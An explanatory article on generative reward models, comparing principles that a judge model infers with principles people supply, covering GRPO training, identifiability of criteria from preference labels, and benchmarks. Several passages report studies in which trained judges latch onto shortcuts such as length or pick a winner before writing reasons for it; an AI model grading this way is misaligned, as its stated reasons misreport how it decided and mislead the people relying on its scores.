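# Inferred and supplied principles in generative reward models

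## Reward models that state their criteria before judging

A reward model is a model that grades the output of an AI system. Developers of chat assistants build one because no formula can measure the qualities they care about, such as helpfulness or tact, and people cannot read every response a model produces in training. Instead, people compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. A second model, the policy, then writes responses and learns from the reward model's scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

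These reward models learn from preference pairs, each of which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the response an annotator preferred. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example. The prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Suppose the annotator chose A. The label records that choice but not the reason for it. The annotator may have rejected B because it lists three species instead of two, or may just like short answers. These reasons would lead to different choices on other pairs, but the label is consistent with both.

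More labels narrow down the criteria that could explain them, but don't provide a readable statement of those criteria. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) points out that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and that nobody can feasibly summarise their combined effect. The labels also conflict. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators agree only 63–73% of the time across three well-known RLHF datasets, and attributes most of the disagreement to real differences in individual preferences.

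The labels don't include reasons, so either the reward model has to infer them or people have to write them down and supply them. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Generative RLHF-V*, found that supplying written reasons raised accuracy on the training distribution but lowered it elsewhere. The drop is unexpected, since written reasons add information that the labels lack.

### Scores without reasons

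The older design is the score-only reward model. Developers take a language model and attach a small extra layer, the score head, which converts the model's final internal state into a single number. To train it they borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the preferred response gets the score s_w and the other one s_l, the formula sets the probability of the annotator's choice at σ(s_w − s_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises

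loss = −log σ(s_w − s_l)

over all the pairs. Say the model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the probability drops to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The push on the score difference is one minus the predicted probability, so the swapped case moves the model about four and a half times as hard as the correct one. Only the difference matters: scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5.

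This loss does not depend on why A won, so a model can lower it by using any feature that separates winners from losers, including features that no annotator would defend. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example, in which the model will likely come to favour verbosity if most of the preferred answers in a dataset are the longer ones. Someone who sees only the scores 2.0 and 0.5 cannot tell whether the count of species or the length of the answer produced them.

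### Writing the judgment out

A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgment as text, from which a short program reads off scores or a choice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, place it at one end of a range, with score-only models at the other and "semi-scalar" models, which write a critique and also compute a number, in between. Zhou and colleagues describe the generative version as a function:

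{P*, r, s_w, s_l} = R(x, y_w, y_l)

Here x is the prompt, y_w and y_l are the preferred and dispreferred responses, P* is a list of principles, and r is the reasoning. A principle is a plain-language criterion for judging one response better than another. Many recent papers use the term "rubric" for a list of such principles, often with weights. The subscripts w and l show the preference label to the reader, but the model sees only "Response 1" and "Response 2".

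Zhou and colleagues instruct the model to write three lines. The first lists criteria specific to the query, with a weight for each. The second compares the responses under those criteria, and the third gives each response an overall score from 1 to 10, which serves as the verdict. For the ocean pair, a model might write that the answer should contain the requested number of species (weight 60%) and that the species should live in the sea (40%). It might then note that both responses meet the second criterion but only A meets the first, and give A a 9 and the other response a 6.

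The order matters because a language model produces text from left to right, and everything it has already written becomes input for what follows. Principles written first can therefore shape the comparison and the scores. But they may not, because the model could already have picked a winner from surface features and then write criteria that favor it.

### Rewarding the verdict

Preference data contains labels but no written judgments for a model to imitate. The common training recipe therefore has the model write its own judgments and checks only their final verdicts against the labels.

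1. Give the model one preference pair without its label and sample several complete judgments, with enough randomness that they differ. Zhou and colleagues draw eight.
2. Read the two scores off each judgment. The judgment earns +1 if the preferred response has the higher score and −1 if it has the lower score or ties. This is the verdict reward.
3. Compare each judgment's reward with the rewards of the others in its group, to get a number called the advantage.
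4. Adjust the model so that the text of judgments with a positive advantage becomes more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely.

Steps 3 and 4 use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needed a second network of comparable size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward, which it subtracts from each reward before dividing by the group's standard deviation.

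If six of the eight judgments favour A, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so each correct judgment gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If only two of the eight are right, the numbers turn round: +1.73 for the correct ones and −0.58 for the rest. The rarer outcome always carries more weight per judgment. The normalisation also disposes of a small discrepancy in *Generative RLHF-V*, where the text gives rewards of +1 and −1 and the code in the appendix pays 1 and 0. Both scales lead to the same advantages. (The code also pays 0 when it cannot find exactly two valid scores, which gives the model a reason to keep to the format.)

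When all eight judgments of a pair agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair. To avoid this, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, test their model eight times on each candidate pair, keep the pairs it judges correctly two to six times, and train on 5,000 of those.

GRPO keeps updates small in two ways. It clips the gain from moving any token's probability too far from its value in the model that drew the samples, and it penalizes drift from a fixed reference model. Liu and colleagues use a larger drift penalty than usual, instead of a separate format reward, to keep the output well formed.

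This training reinforces good principles only to the extent that they make correct verdicts more frequent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO in its standard form assigns the same value to every token of an output. The line that names the criteria therefore gets as much credit as the final scores, whichever of them deserved it. A judgment with a sensible principle misses the reward if a slip in the final scores makes its verdict wrong. A judgment based on an irrelevant principle earns the full reward if its verdict is correct, which would happen half the time if it chose between two responses at random.

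Chen and colleagues took a model that had already learned to write criteria, a local verdict under each criterion, and an overall verdict, and trained it further with the verdict reward. On the validation split of HelpSteer3, a preference dataset with written human feedback, overall accuracy rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but the accuracy of the local verdicts fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. A language model had organised the human comments into the reference judgments used to score local verdicts, so the absolute levels of local accuracy deserve some caution, but both versions of the model were scored against the same judgments. The full method adds guidance from reference principles and a second, frozen model that checks each criterion separately. With these additions, local accuracy reached 65.75% and overall accuracy 76.68%. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily reduce local accuracy;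 the decline appeared when the reward depended only on the overall verdict.

### Imitating written judgments

The alternative to rewarding verdicts is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce finished judgments word by word. The loss is the negative log-probability of each token in the target text, including both the reasoning and the final choice. *DeepSeekMath* describes both methods with one formula, in which every training method multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 for supervised fine-tuning, while for GRPO it rises and falls with the reward and can be negative. Supervised fine-tuning therefore cannot penalize a bad judgment, which can only be left out of the training data.

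The reward model also needs judgments to imitate. Experts can write them, but this costs far more than collecting labels. A larger model can also write them. Chen and colleagues had a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model annotate about 109,000 pairs and kept only the judgments that agreed with the dataset's preference label. Alternatively, the reward model can learn from its own successful judgments.

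Mahan and colleagues tried the last option with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. Before this training, the model reached 67.75% accuracy on held-out pairs by reasoning first. They sampled its judgments and fine-tuned it on those with the correct verdict, which left accuracy almost unchanged at 67.4%. Accuracy reached 73.9% when they also used the incorrect judgments and trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a good text relative to a bad one. Ye and colleagues saw the same ordering on datasets for creative writing, mathematics and code. They suggest that a model that only imitates correct judgments can lower its loss a good deal by learning their shared phrasing, without learning to check which answer contains the errors. For example, "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" and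 its mirror image are worded almost identically, but both can be correct for different pairs. Both experiments used DPO, whereas the recipe above uses GRPO, so they support learning from bad judgments in general more than any particular algorithm.

Most developers combine the methods, starting with imitation to teach the format. *RM-R1* (2025) distils written judgments into its model and then applies reinforcement learning on preference data. *RubricRM* (2026), which judges generated images, follows the same order because imitation does not directly optimise preference accuracy. Liu and colleagues began with a round of imitation on the model's own correct judgments. For pairs that the model could not get right unaided, they added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint. They noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in the resulting critiques, especially on reasoning tasks, since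 a model given the answer has less need to examine the responses. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, start from models that can already follow instructions.

### Where a principle can come from

With the machinery in place, the ocean pair can show the different routes by which a principle reaches a judgment.

The model can infer the principles itself. Liu and colleagues formalize this as sampling twice from one model. The first sample gives the principles, based on the prompt and the responses, and the second gives the critique, based on the prompt, the responses and the principles. For the ocean pair, an inferred principle might be "names exactly as many species as the user asked for". For a prompt about a bereavement, the same model would write different principles. Mahan and colleagues' trained judge did roughly this in the ocean example. It first faulted A for lacking depth, then wrote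 that the question asks for two species and B names three, and chose A.

A model can also infer principles before it sees any response. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), one model writes principles from the instruction alone, and a second, fixed model scores each response under them. The first model earns a reward when the preferred response scores higher. This works for the ocean prompt, where the number two is in the instruction. It would work less well if B had listed an invented fish, since few people would think to write a principle against that in advance.

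People can also supply the principle, as text in the prompt. The critique then depends on a list that is the same whatever the responses contain. In Align-Anything, the dataset on which Zhou and colleagues trained their judges, the annotation principle stresses instruction following, clarity and informativeness. Apply that to the ocean pair and a difficulty shows at once. Instruction following favours A, with its two species, and informativeness arguably favours B. The list does not settle which should win, so the model still has to weigh the items. Mahan and colleagues print an untrained model's judgment of the same pair, in which it works through factors that its prompt had named. Under helpfulness it found B's longer list potentially more useful. (The two judges differ in their training as well, so the contrast illustrates the problem without measuring it.)

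Reference principles are principles that somebody wrote in advance. If they are in the prompt throughout training, they affect what the model learns to write. An experimenter can instead add them only at test time, after the judge's training is over. Zhou and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment, partly in response to Self-Principled Critique Tuning, the training method of Liu and colleagues.

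Supplying principles goes back to Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and had a language model pick the better response in each comparison according to one principle drawn at random. They then trained a score-only reward model on those choices and human labels for helpfulness. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that such principles are specific enough to carry some of the designers' preferences, whereas the principles behind ordinary RLHF tend to be thin.

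A principle can also be a training target. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a comparison model to output the dataset's annotation principle, followed by the scores that the dataset records. At test time, this model needs no list of principles in its prompt because it has learned to produce one. But the same principle applies to the whole dataset, so a model could learn to recite it regardless of the two responses. It would write "instruction following, clarity, informativeness" for the ocean pair, as for any other pair.

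Chen and colleagues use a softer version, with a separate reference list for each pair. The model first writes its judgment without seeing the list. The training program then computes how probable each token would have been if the model had seen the list, and gives more weight to the tokens that the list makes more likely. The model never has to copy the list, and it doesn't need one after training.

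All of these routes concern judging a single pair, which is a different task from extracting principles from a whole dataset. A model that infers principles while judging has no label to go by, and its list serves only that pair. An extraction method starts from the labels and looks for principles that would explain them. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) moves toward extraction by generating five candidate lists for each labelled pair and refining or discarding any from which a second check fails to recover the label. Inverse Constitutional AI goes further by using a language model to turn human annotations into a constitution, a short list of principles meant to explain many judgments at once.

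A constitution has to be short, so its entries must be more general than criteria written for a single pair. Zhou and colleagues' helpfulness data holds about 30,000 pairs, and a judge that infers its criteria could write a different list for each. In a constitution for the same data, "names exactly two species" would be too specific to include. The constitution would need something like "respects limits stated in the request", which covers many more pairs but leaves more of each judgment to the executor, the model or rule that turns the list into a verdict. Once someone puts the extracted list into a judge's prompt, its entries act as supplied principles, even though they came from the labels.

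## What preference labels can and cannot teach about principles

Zhou and colleagues assume that a set of human principles underlies the labels in a preference dataset, and they claim that a model can infer those principles from the choices alone through reinforcement learning. If so, a written list would only repeat what the model can learn in training. We can use simple probability to work out when this claim can hold, without training a judge.

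### Choosing a principle and applying it

Let p stand for the principles a judge works from, whether that is one criterion or a weighted list. The probability of a verdict is then a sum over all the lists the judge might write:

P(verdict | pair) = Σ_p P(verdict | p, pair) · P(p | pair)

P(p | pair) is the probability that the judge writes principle p for a given pair of responses, and P(verdict | p, pair) is the probability that it reaches a given verdict when applying that principle. Suppose that on some pair the judge writes a factuality principle 70% of the time and a length principle 30% of the time. It picks response A in 90% of its factuality judgments and 40% of its length judgments, so overall it picks A with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%. Putting the factuality principle in the prompt makes P(p | pair) equal to 1 for that principle and 0 for every other, which raises the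 probability of A to 90%.

That last step assumes the judge bases its choice on the text it receives. The formula also holds for a judge that picks its winner first, but giving that judge a different principle might change very little.

Some recent systems build the mixture into their design. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, have one model sample a rubric and a second model sample a verdict given that rubric, and they train both for correct verdicts. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, treat the rubric as a latent variable, an unobserved cause of the label. Given a rubric, they set the probability that the preferred response wins to σ(J_w − J_l), where J_w and J_l are the scores a frozen judge gives the two responses under that rubric. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again,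 with scores that now depend on a text. (In both systems the rubric depends on the prompt alone.)

### What the gradient trains

The probability of a whole judgment is the probability of its principles times the probability of everything that follows them. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the policy gradient, the direction in which reinforcement learning adjusts the model, splits in two:

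gradient = E[R · ∇ log π(p | pair)] + E[R · ∇ log π(v | p, pair)]

Here π is the judge, v is the criticism and verdict that follow the principles, R is the verdict reward, and E averages over sampled judgments. The term with π(p | pair) makes principles more likely if correct verdicts tend to follow them. The term with π(v | p, pair) improves how the judge applies whichever principles are already in its context.

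When the prompt supplies the principles p, the judge doesn't sample them, so the term with π(p | pair) is zero. Training teaches the judge only to apply the supplied list, not to find another when that list fits badly.

Supplying the principles, on the other hand, makes learning steadier. Xu and colleagues derive the variance of the judge's gradient and the rubric writer's gradient. When the rubric is frozen, the only noise in the judge's gradient comes from its uncertainty about the verdict. The rubric writer's gradient has a further source of noise, because different rubrics lead to different success rates and pull the update in different directions. Xu and colleagues prove that the rubric writer's variance is larger, under an assumption about the relative sizes of the gradients early in training, so they train the judge first. The theorem compares two phases of one method rather than supplied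 and inferred principles directly, but it suggests that a judge with a given list of principles should need fewer preference pairs to learn.

The term for the principles is simple when a judge has only two to choose from. Suppose it writes "more factual is better" with probability q and "longer is better" otherwise, and these rules match the training labels at rates a_F and a_L. Its expected accuracy is q·a_F + (1 − q)·a_L, and the slope with respect to q is a_F − a_L. The pressure toward factuality therefore depends on how much more often the factuality rule matches the training labels than the length rule does, regardless of which rule the annotators had in mind.

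### The same reward for different reasons

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) state this weakness in general form in *Judging the Justification*. The expected verdict reward equals the probability of the correct verdict, averaged over the training pairs. It therefore constrains the left side of the mixture formula but not the individual terms of the sum. A judge that checks facts and a judge that counts words earn the same reward if they are right equally often.

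Developers who train rubric writers on preferences face the same gap. Li and colleagues define a good rubric as one that helps a judge tell the preferred response from the other, which is reasonable if the goal is to reproduce the preference ordering. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* measures fidelity to the task separately from the ability to tell two responses apart. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in emotional-support conversations, a rubric can favour the preferred response even when its weights don't reflect the support strategies in that response.

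*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for advertisements for a product named Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert prefers response B because response A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also choose B. The larger model, o3, compares the lengths and identifies the missing name. The smaller model, o3-mini, credits B for its emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether the advertisements are that short.

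Wang and colleagues also measured how training changes the reasons a model gives. They broke human explanations into single points and counted the share that the model's own list recovered. Training on verdicts alone lowered the share from 0.25 to 0.21, while a reward that also required matching reasons raised it to 0.37. The two runs had nearly identical verdict rewards throughout. Agreement with a human's list is an imperfect measure because, as Sun and colleagues object, a judge can have valid reasons that the human didn't mention. But Wang and colleagues also took a measure that doesn't depend on the human list. Under verdict-only training, the share of reasons that gave one response's merits without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, which suggests that the judge picks a response before it finds reasons for the choice.

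The reasons that preference labels leave out also seem to improve a judge's accuracy. On two benchmarks that differ from the training data, Wang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 76.8% after verdict-only training and 82.9% when the reward for human reasons was added. Rewarding only the reasons failed, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them. The reasons applied to particular pairs, so the result doesn't show that a fixed, general list would help.

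### Invented case 1: the longer answer is usually the factual one

Suppose annotators always prefer the more factual response. In 90% of the training pairs, this is also the longer response, but in a new set of pairs it is longer only half the time. A judge that inferred "longer is better" is right on 90% of the training pairs and 50% of the new ones. A second judge has the correct rule in its prompt, but checking facts is hard, so it applies the rule correctly on 85% of pairs in both sets. It scores 5 points lower than the length judge on the training pairs and 35 points higher on the new ones.

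If a judge could write either rule, a_F − a_L would be 0.85 − 0.90, which is negative, so the verdict reward would push the judge away from the annotators' real criterion. More pairs of the same kind would push it further, but a different mix of pairs would help. If the shorter response is the more factual one in a share d of the training pairs, the length rule is right on 1 − d of them, and factuality earns the higher reward once d exceeds 15%. A judge that checked facts perfectly would not need this change, since the factuality rule would score 100% and the length rule 90%. The labels in this case are enough to identify the right rule, but the judge misses it because the length rule is so much easier to apply.

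In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue for supplying principles to reward models. They note that many preference datasets don't document the criteria their annotators followed, so a model trained only on the choices often learns a spurious correlation, such as a preference for length.

The clearest demonstration of the mechanism is an older one from robotics. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) generated preferences from a known reward function to compare the learned reward with the true one. In one task, a robot arm brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the example movements approach from the front, so the signed difference between spoon and mouth predicts the labels about as well as the distance does. The reward model learned the signed difference. It predicted 97.6% of held-out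 preferences correctly, but gave its highest scores to a spoon that moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head. A robot trained on this reward succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the success rates were 1% and 97%, although the reward model still predicted 93% of held-out preferences correctly.

Tien and colleagues had supplied over 52,000 preferences, so a shortage of labels was not the problem. In another task, removing the irrelevant features from the reward model's input drastically improved the robot's performance. A supplied principle might do something similar for a language model by stating what should count, although the judge still receives the whole response, including its length. The comparison is limited because these reward models were small networks that took numerical features as input and had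 no prior knowledge of what a spoon is for. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what makes an answer good, which gives P(p | pair) a more sensible starting point.

### How far more labels would help

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of its choices would be enough to infer a reward function that leads to the same behaviour. Exhaustiveness matters because if the more factual response were also the longer one in every training pair, no number of labels could show whether the rule was to prefer factual responses or long ones.

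Ambiguity about which reward function is correct is often harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that all the plausible reward functions might lead to the same outcome in a given application, so there is no need to know which one is correct. For example, it doesn't matter whether a judge rewards length or factuality if the longer response in every pair is also the more factual one, but it does matter once a dataset includes pairs where the shorter response is more factual.

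Random labeling mistakes make principles harder to tell apart but don't change their ranking. If annotators make such mistakes on a share ε of pairs, the difference between any two principles' accuracies shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. With ε at 30%, the 5-point gap of the first case becomes 2 points, and a learner needs about six times as many pairs to detect it. Mistakes that follow a surface feature can change the ranking or increase the lead of the wrong principle. If hurried annotators just pick the longer response on a fifth of the pairs, the length rule's lead over an 85% factuality judge grows from 5 points to about 8.

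*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that noisy comparisons reveal how much better one option is, while noiseless ones reveal only the order. People err more often on close calls, so the error rate indicates how close the options are. This works if the errors follow the assumed formula, but annotators may disagree for quite different reasons.

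Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced-choice labels reveal only the average preference, and so can't show why annotators disagree. Suppose annotators split evenly on a pair of responses. They may all be unsure and effectively flip a coin. Half may always favour A and half always favour B, because they hold different criteria. Or they may all consider the responses equal and pick one because the form requires it. Anonymous labels look identical in all three cases, however many are collected.

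Two changes to the questions can separate these situations. When annotators answer the same question twice, those with a settled criterion repeat their choice, while those who are guessing contradict it half the time. Allowing a "neither" answer reveals the hidden ties. Saravanan and colleagues show that the two changes together recover everything in their model, and they confirm this on synthetic data. The theorem concerns disagreement on single queries, not which criteria people hold. Still, it implies fairly directly that ordinary labels cannot determine whether a judge should look for one principle that annotators apply unreliably or two that they apply well.

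Some principles don't show up in single comparisons. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study what they call inseparable priorities, where the right choice in one case depends on the choices made in others. Proportionality is one example, since a person may want a decision rule not to place its harms mostly on one group, and no individual decision reveals whether it does. Flanigan and Si prove that the most strongly inseparable priorities can't be detected from pairwise data, even by a learner who knows they might exist. They propose asking people for their priorities directly, in text.

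This supports using written principles to find out what people want, but it helps a pairwise judge less. A judge given the principle "spread harms evenly across groups" and one pair of responses still doesn't have the other cases on which the answer depends.

### Invented case 2: the annotators change their criterion

Now suppose that the new annotators judge safety, but the supplied list still specifies factuality. Safe responses are often factual too, so the factuality judge matches the new labels on 60% of pairs. Another judge writes its own principles. It identifies safety as the criterion on 80% of pairs and matches the labels on 85% of those. On the remaining 20% it uses factuality and matches the labels 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 80%.

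The result depends on the 80%, which the training labels don't guarantee because they rewarded factuality. If the judge applies a safety principle to a question about mixing household chemicals, it is using knowledge that it learned before this training and that the training left intact. The requirement isn't very demanding, though. The judge would beat the supplied list if it recognised safety on just over 29% of the pairs, even if it otherwise fell back on a length rule that was right half the time.

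One could rewrite the list of principles. A judge that had a safety rule in its prompt and applied it correctly 85% of the time would beat one that infers its principles. Yu and colleagues want this flexibility because a customer-service chatbot may need brevity where a research assistant needs detail, and the operator can specify which. They also object to judges that pick their own principles, because people with different criteria can reasonably rank the same two responses in opposite orders, and studying the responses won't reveal which order the user wants. But somebody has to know the new criterion to write it down, and they say many datasets don't record it.

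A single list also has trouble when the criterion changes from prompt to prompt. Imagine that half the prompts ask for code and half for condolences. Judging by correctness gets 90% of the code pairs and 50% of the condolence pairs, and judging by warmth does the reverse. Either rule alone averages 70%. A judge that chose between them at random would also average 70%, and one that chose the suitable rule three times out of four would reach 80%. In general, the accuracy of a judge that infers is

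Σ_p (average use of p × average accuracy of p) + Σ_p Cov(use of p, accuracy of p)

where the averages and the covariance run over pairs. The part without the covariance is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the accuracy of the best single principle. Inference beats that principle only through the covariance, by using each principle more on the pairs where it works.

Even if the list includes both correctness and warmth, they can conflict, as they did for the ocean pair. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a flat list also doesn't specify which entries apply in which context. The judge therefore still has to infer how to weigh the entries. Zhou and colleagues report the opposite failure in their case studies, where judges given predefined principles followed them rigidly and wrote fewer criteria suited to the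 responses.

### When each side should win

A judge given a principle p₀ is more accurate than one that infers its principles if its accuracy on the new pairs exceeds the average of Σ_p P(correct | p, pair) · P(p | pair) over those pairs, where P(p | pair) is the weight the inferring judge gives principle p. (The two judges may also differ in how well they apply a given principle, since their training differs.) Supplied principles should therefore work better when somebody knows the criterion behind the new labels, one list suits nearly all the pairs, and the training data reward a shortcut that fails on the new pairs. Inferred principles should work better when the supplied list describes the wrong annotators or the criterion varies from prompt to prompt, provided that the pair shows which criterion applies and training hasn't taught the judge to ignore it.

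## Measuring accuracy on preference sets the model was not trained on

To find out which kind of judge does better on new pairs, researchers train it on one preference set, stop the training, and show it pairs from another set without their labels. The usual measure is

accuracy = (number of pairs with s_w > s_l) / (number of pairs)

where s_w and s_l are again the judge's scores for the preferred and the dispreferred response. Guessing gets 50%, provided the judge never gives a tie. A generative judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10 will sometimes score two responses equally, which a score-only model almost never does. If ties count as errors, a judge that ties on 6% of pairs scores 3 points lower than it would if a coin toss settled them.

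A new preference set can differ from the training set in its prompts, the models that wrote the responses, the annotators, or the criterion the annotators applied. New prompts and responses can reveal that a reward model uses response length as a shortcut for judging quality. A new criterion is mainly a problem for models that are given a list of principles, because the list may not match it.

### The preference sets in the central experiment

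Zhou and colleagues trained their judges on Align-Anything and tested them on three other sets. All four sets contain questions about images, with answers in text.

**Align-Anything.** *Align Anything* (Ji and colleagues, 2024) presents about 200,000 items of preference data across eight tasks involving text, images, audio and video. Zhou and colleagues use 30,000 from the task that pairs an image question with text answers. The prompts come from 24 older datasets, which Ji and colleagues reworked with models such as GPT-4o, and 27 models wrote the responses for the eight tasks. People and AI models shared the labelling, scoring each response from 0 to 3 on several dimensions and giving reasons. Three dimensions apply to every task: whether the response does what the prompt asks, whether it respects logic and science, and how thorough it is.

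Zhou and colleagues' three-part annotation principle for this set omits logic and science and adds clarity, which may come from a dimension specific to image questions. So even on the training distribution, the "correct" list of principles is a paraphrase of what the annotators worked from.

**BeaverTails-V** is a safety preference set. To build it, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, searched the web for images in 20 categories of harm and had a vision-language model write eight prompts for each image, using both jailbreak strategies and ordinary instructions. Several other models answered about 32,000 of these prompts. Ji and colleagues usually paired a randomly chosen response to a prompt with the response least similar to it. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) lists about 30,000 training examples and about 590 test examples,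 with 28 to 30 test examples per category.

The safety scores run from −3 to +3. A bare refusal gets 0 or 1, while a refusal that warns the user and explains the danger gets 2 or 3. A one-word principle such as "harmlessness" would not specify that the second kind is better. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that GPT-4o labels as accurately and consistently as people do, which implies that GPT-4o did much of the annotation. Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, answered 3.6% of the prompts unsafely when given only the text and 27.6% when also given the image.

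LLaVA-Critic is the name of both a dataset and a judge trained on it. *LLaVA-Critic* (2024) describes 113,000 training examples, some scoring one response and others ranking two. A smaller version has 42,000 scoring examples and 11,000 ranking examples. Each prompt includes its own evaluation criteria, so no single list covers the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues call the scores "expert-annotated", but they also call GPT-4o an "expert", so it is unclear from the phrase whether people gave the scores.

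Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *MLLM-as-a-Judge* to test how well models score a single answer, compare two answers, and rank a batch. They found that models came close to human judgments when comparing two answers but diverged from them when scoring or ranking. Zhou and colleagues report that the scoring task has over 5,000 question-answer pairs, which human experts rated from 1 to 5 under a predefined principle. They use that task separately, to test scores, and describe the data available for their accuracy test as limited. This is the only one of the three test sets whose labels clearly come from people.

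All three test sets differ from the training data in several ways at once. BeaverTails-V has different prompts, different responses, a different criterion, and probably a different mix of annotators. If a judge does worse on it, the accuracy figure cannot show which difference was responsible. Zhou and colleagues use the set only for harmlessness, but it has separate helpfulness and safety labels for the same pairs. Scoring one judge against both sets of labels would change the criterion while keeping the prompts and responses fixed.

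### Text benchmarks

Research on text-only reward models relies more on shared benchmarks. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes the original RewardBench, among other tests, as a fixed set of ranked pairs. By September 2026, *Diffusion Reward Models* was reporting results on five benchmarks. It used the second version of RewardBench instead of the first, and still used PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) and RMB, alongside RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

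| Benchmark | Contents | Basis for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench v2 | 1,865 prompts, each with one preferred response and several rejected ones | Six categories, including factuality, mathematics and safety |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs | Human preferences |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | Checkable answers in mathematics, science, code and instruction following |
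| RMB | Pairs and larger groups of responses | Helpfulness or harmlessness |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, each with three preferred and three rejected responses | Content, with length and style varied |
| JudgeBench | 620 pairs, written by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Objective correctness |

Scores on different preference benchmarks are hard to compare because the benchmarks use different formats. In most of RewardBench v2, the judge has to pick the best of four responses, so random guessing scores 25%. If a judge preferred the best response to each of the other three 87% of the time, and the three comparisons were independent, it would pick the best of four only 66% of the time.

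A reward model that does well on one benchmark can do poorly on another. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a score-based reward model, gets 76.7% on RewardBench v2, one of the highest results in *Diffusion Reward Models*, but only 52.3% on PPE Preference and 53.4% on RMB's pairs, where guessing would get about 50%. Evidence that a method generalises should therefore come from more than one unfamiliar test set, preferably sets that differ from the training data in different ways.

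*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) lists four newer benchmarks for image judges that extend MLLM-as-a-Judge. VL-RewardBench collects cases that are hard even for the best models, Multimodal RewardBench adds expert knowledge and safety, Judge Anything covers video and audio, and MM-RLHF offers more data with finer annotation. According to the paper, this work still does not critically examine how reliable the judges are.

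### How high a judge could score

An accuracy of 75% might be excellent on one test set and poor on another, so Zhou and colleagues include an "expert" for each set as a point of comparison. For BeaverTails-V and LLaVA-Critic, the expert is a reward model they trained on that set. For MLLM-as-a-Judge, they had too little data to train one, so they used GPT-4o.

A reward model trained on the target set has learned from the same kind of labels as those in the test, including any quirks of the annotators, so its accuracy gives a rough idea of how predictable the labels are. If an untrained judge gets 65%, a judge trained elsewhere gets 75%, and this expert gets 80%, training elsewhere has closed two-thirds of the gap. GPT-4o is a different kind of expert, a stronger judge that is also out of distribution because it was not trained for this test. On the scoring task, its scores have a correlation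 of just 0.48 with the human ratings, so a judge could match it without reaching the limit of the data.

Disagreement among annotators sets that limit. Let p be the share of annotators who would prefer response A in some pair. Two annotators picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best possible judge always gives the majority's choice, so it matches a random annotator with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If the average agreement over all pairs is G, the best possible accuracy lies between

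G and (1 + √(2G − 1)) / 2

It reaches the upper value when annotators disagree equally on every pair, and the lower value when they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

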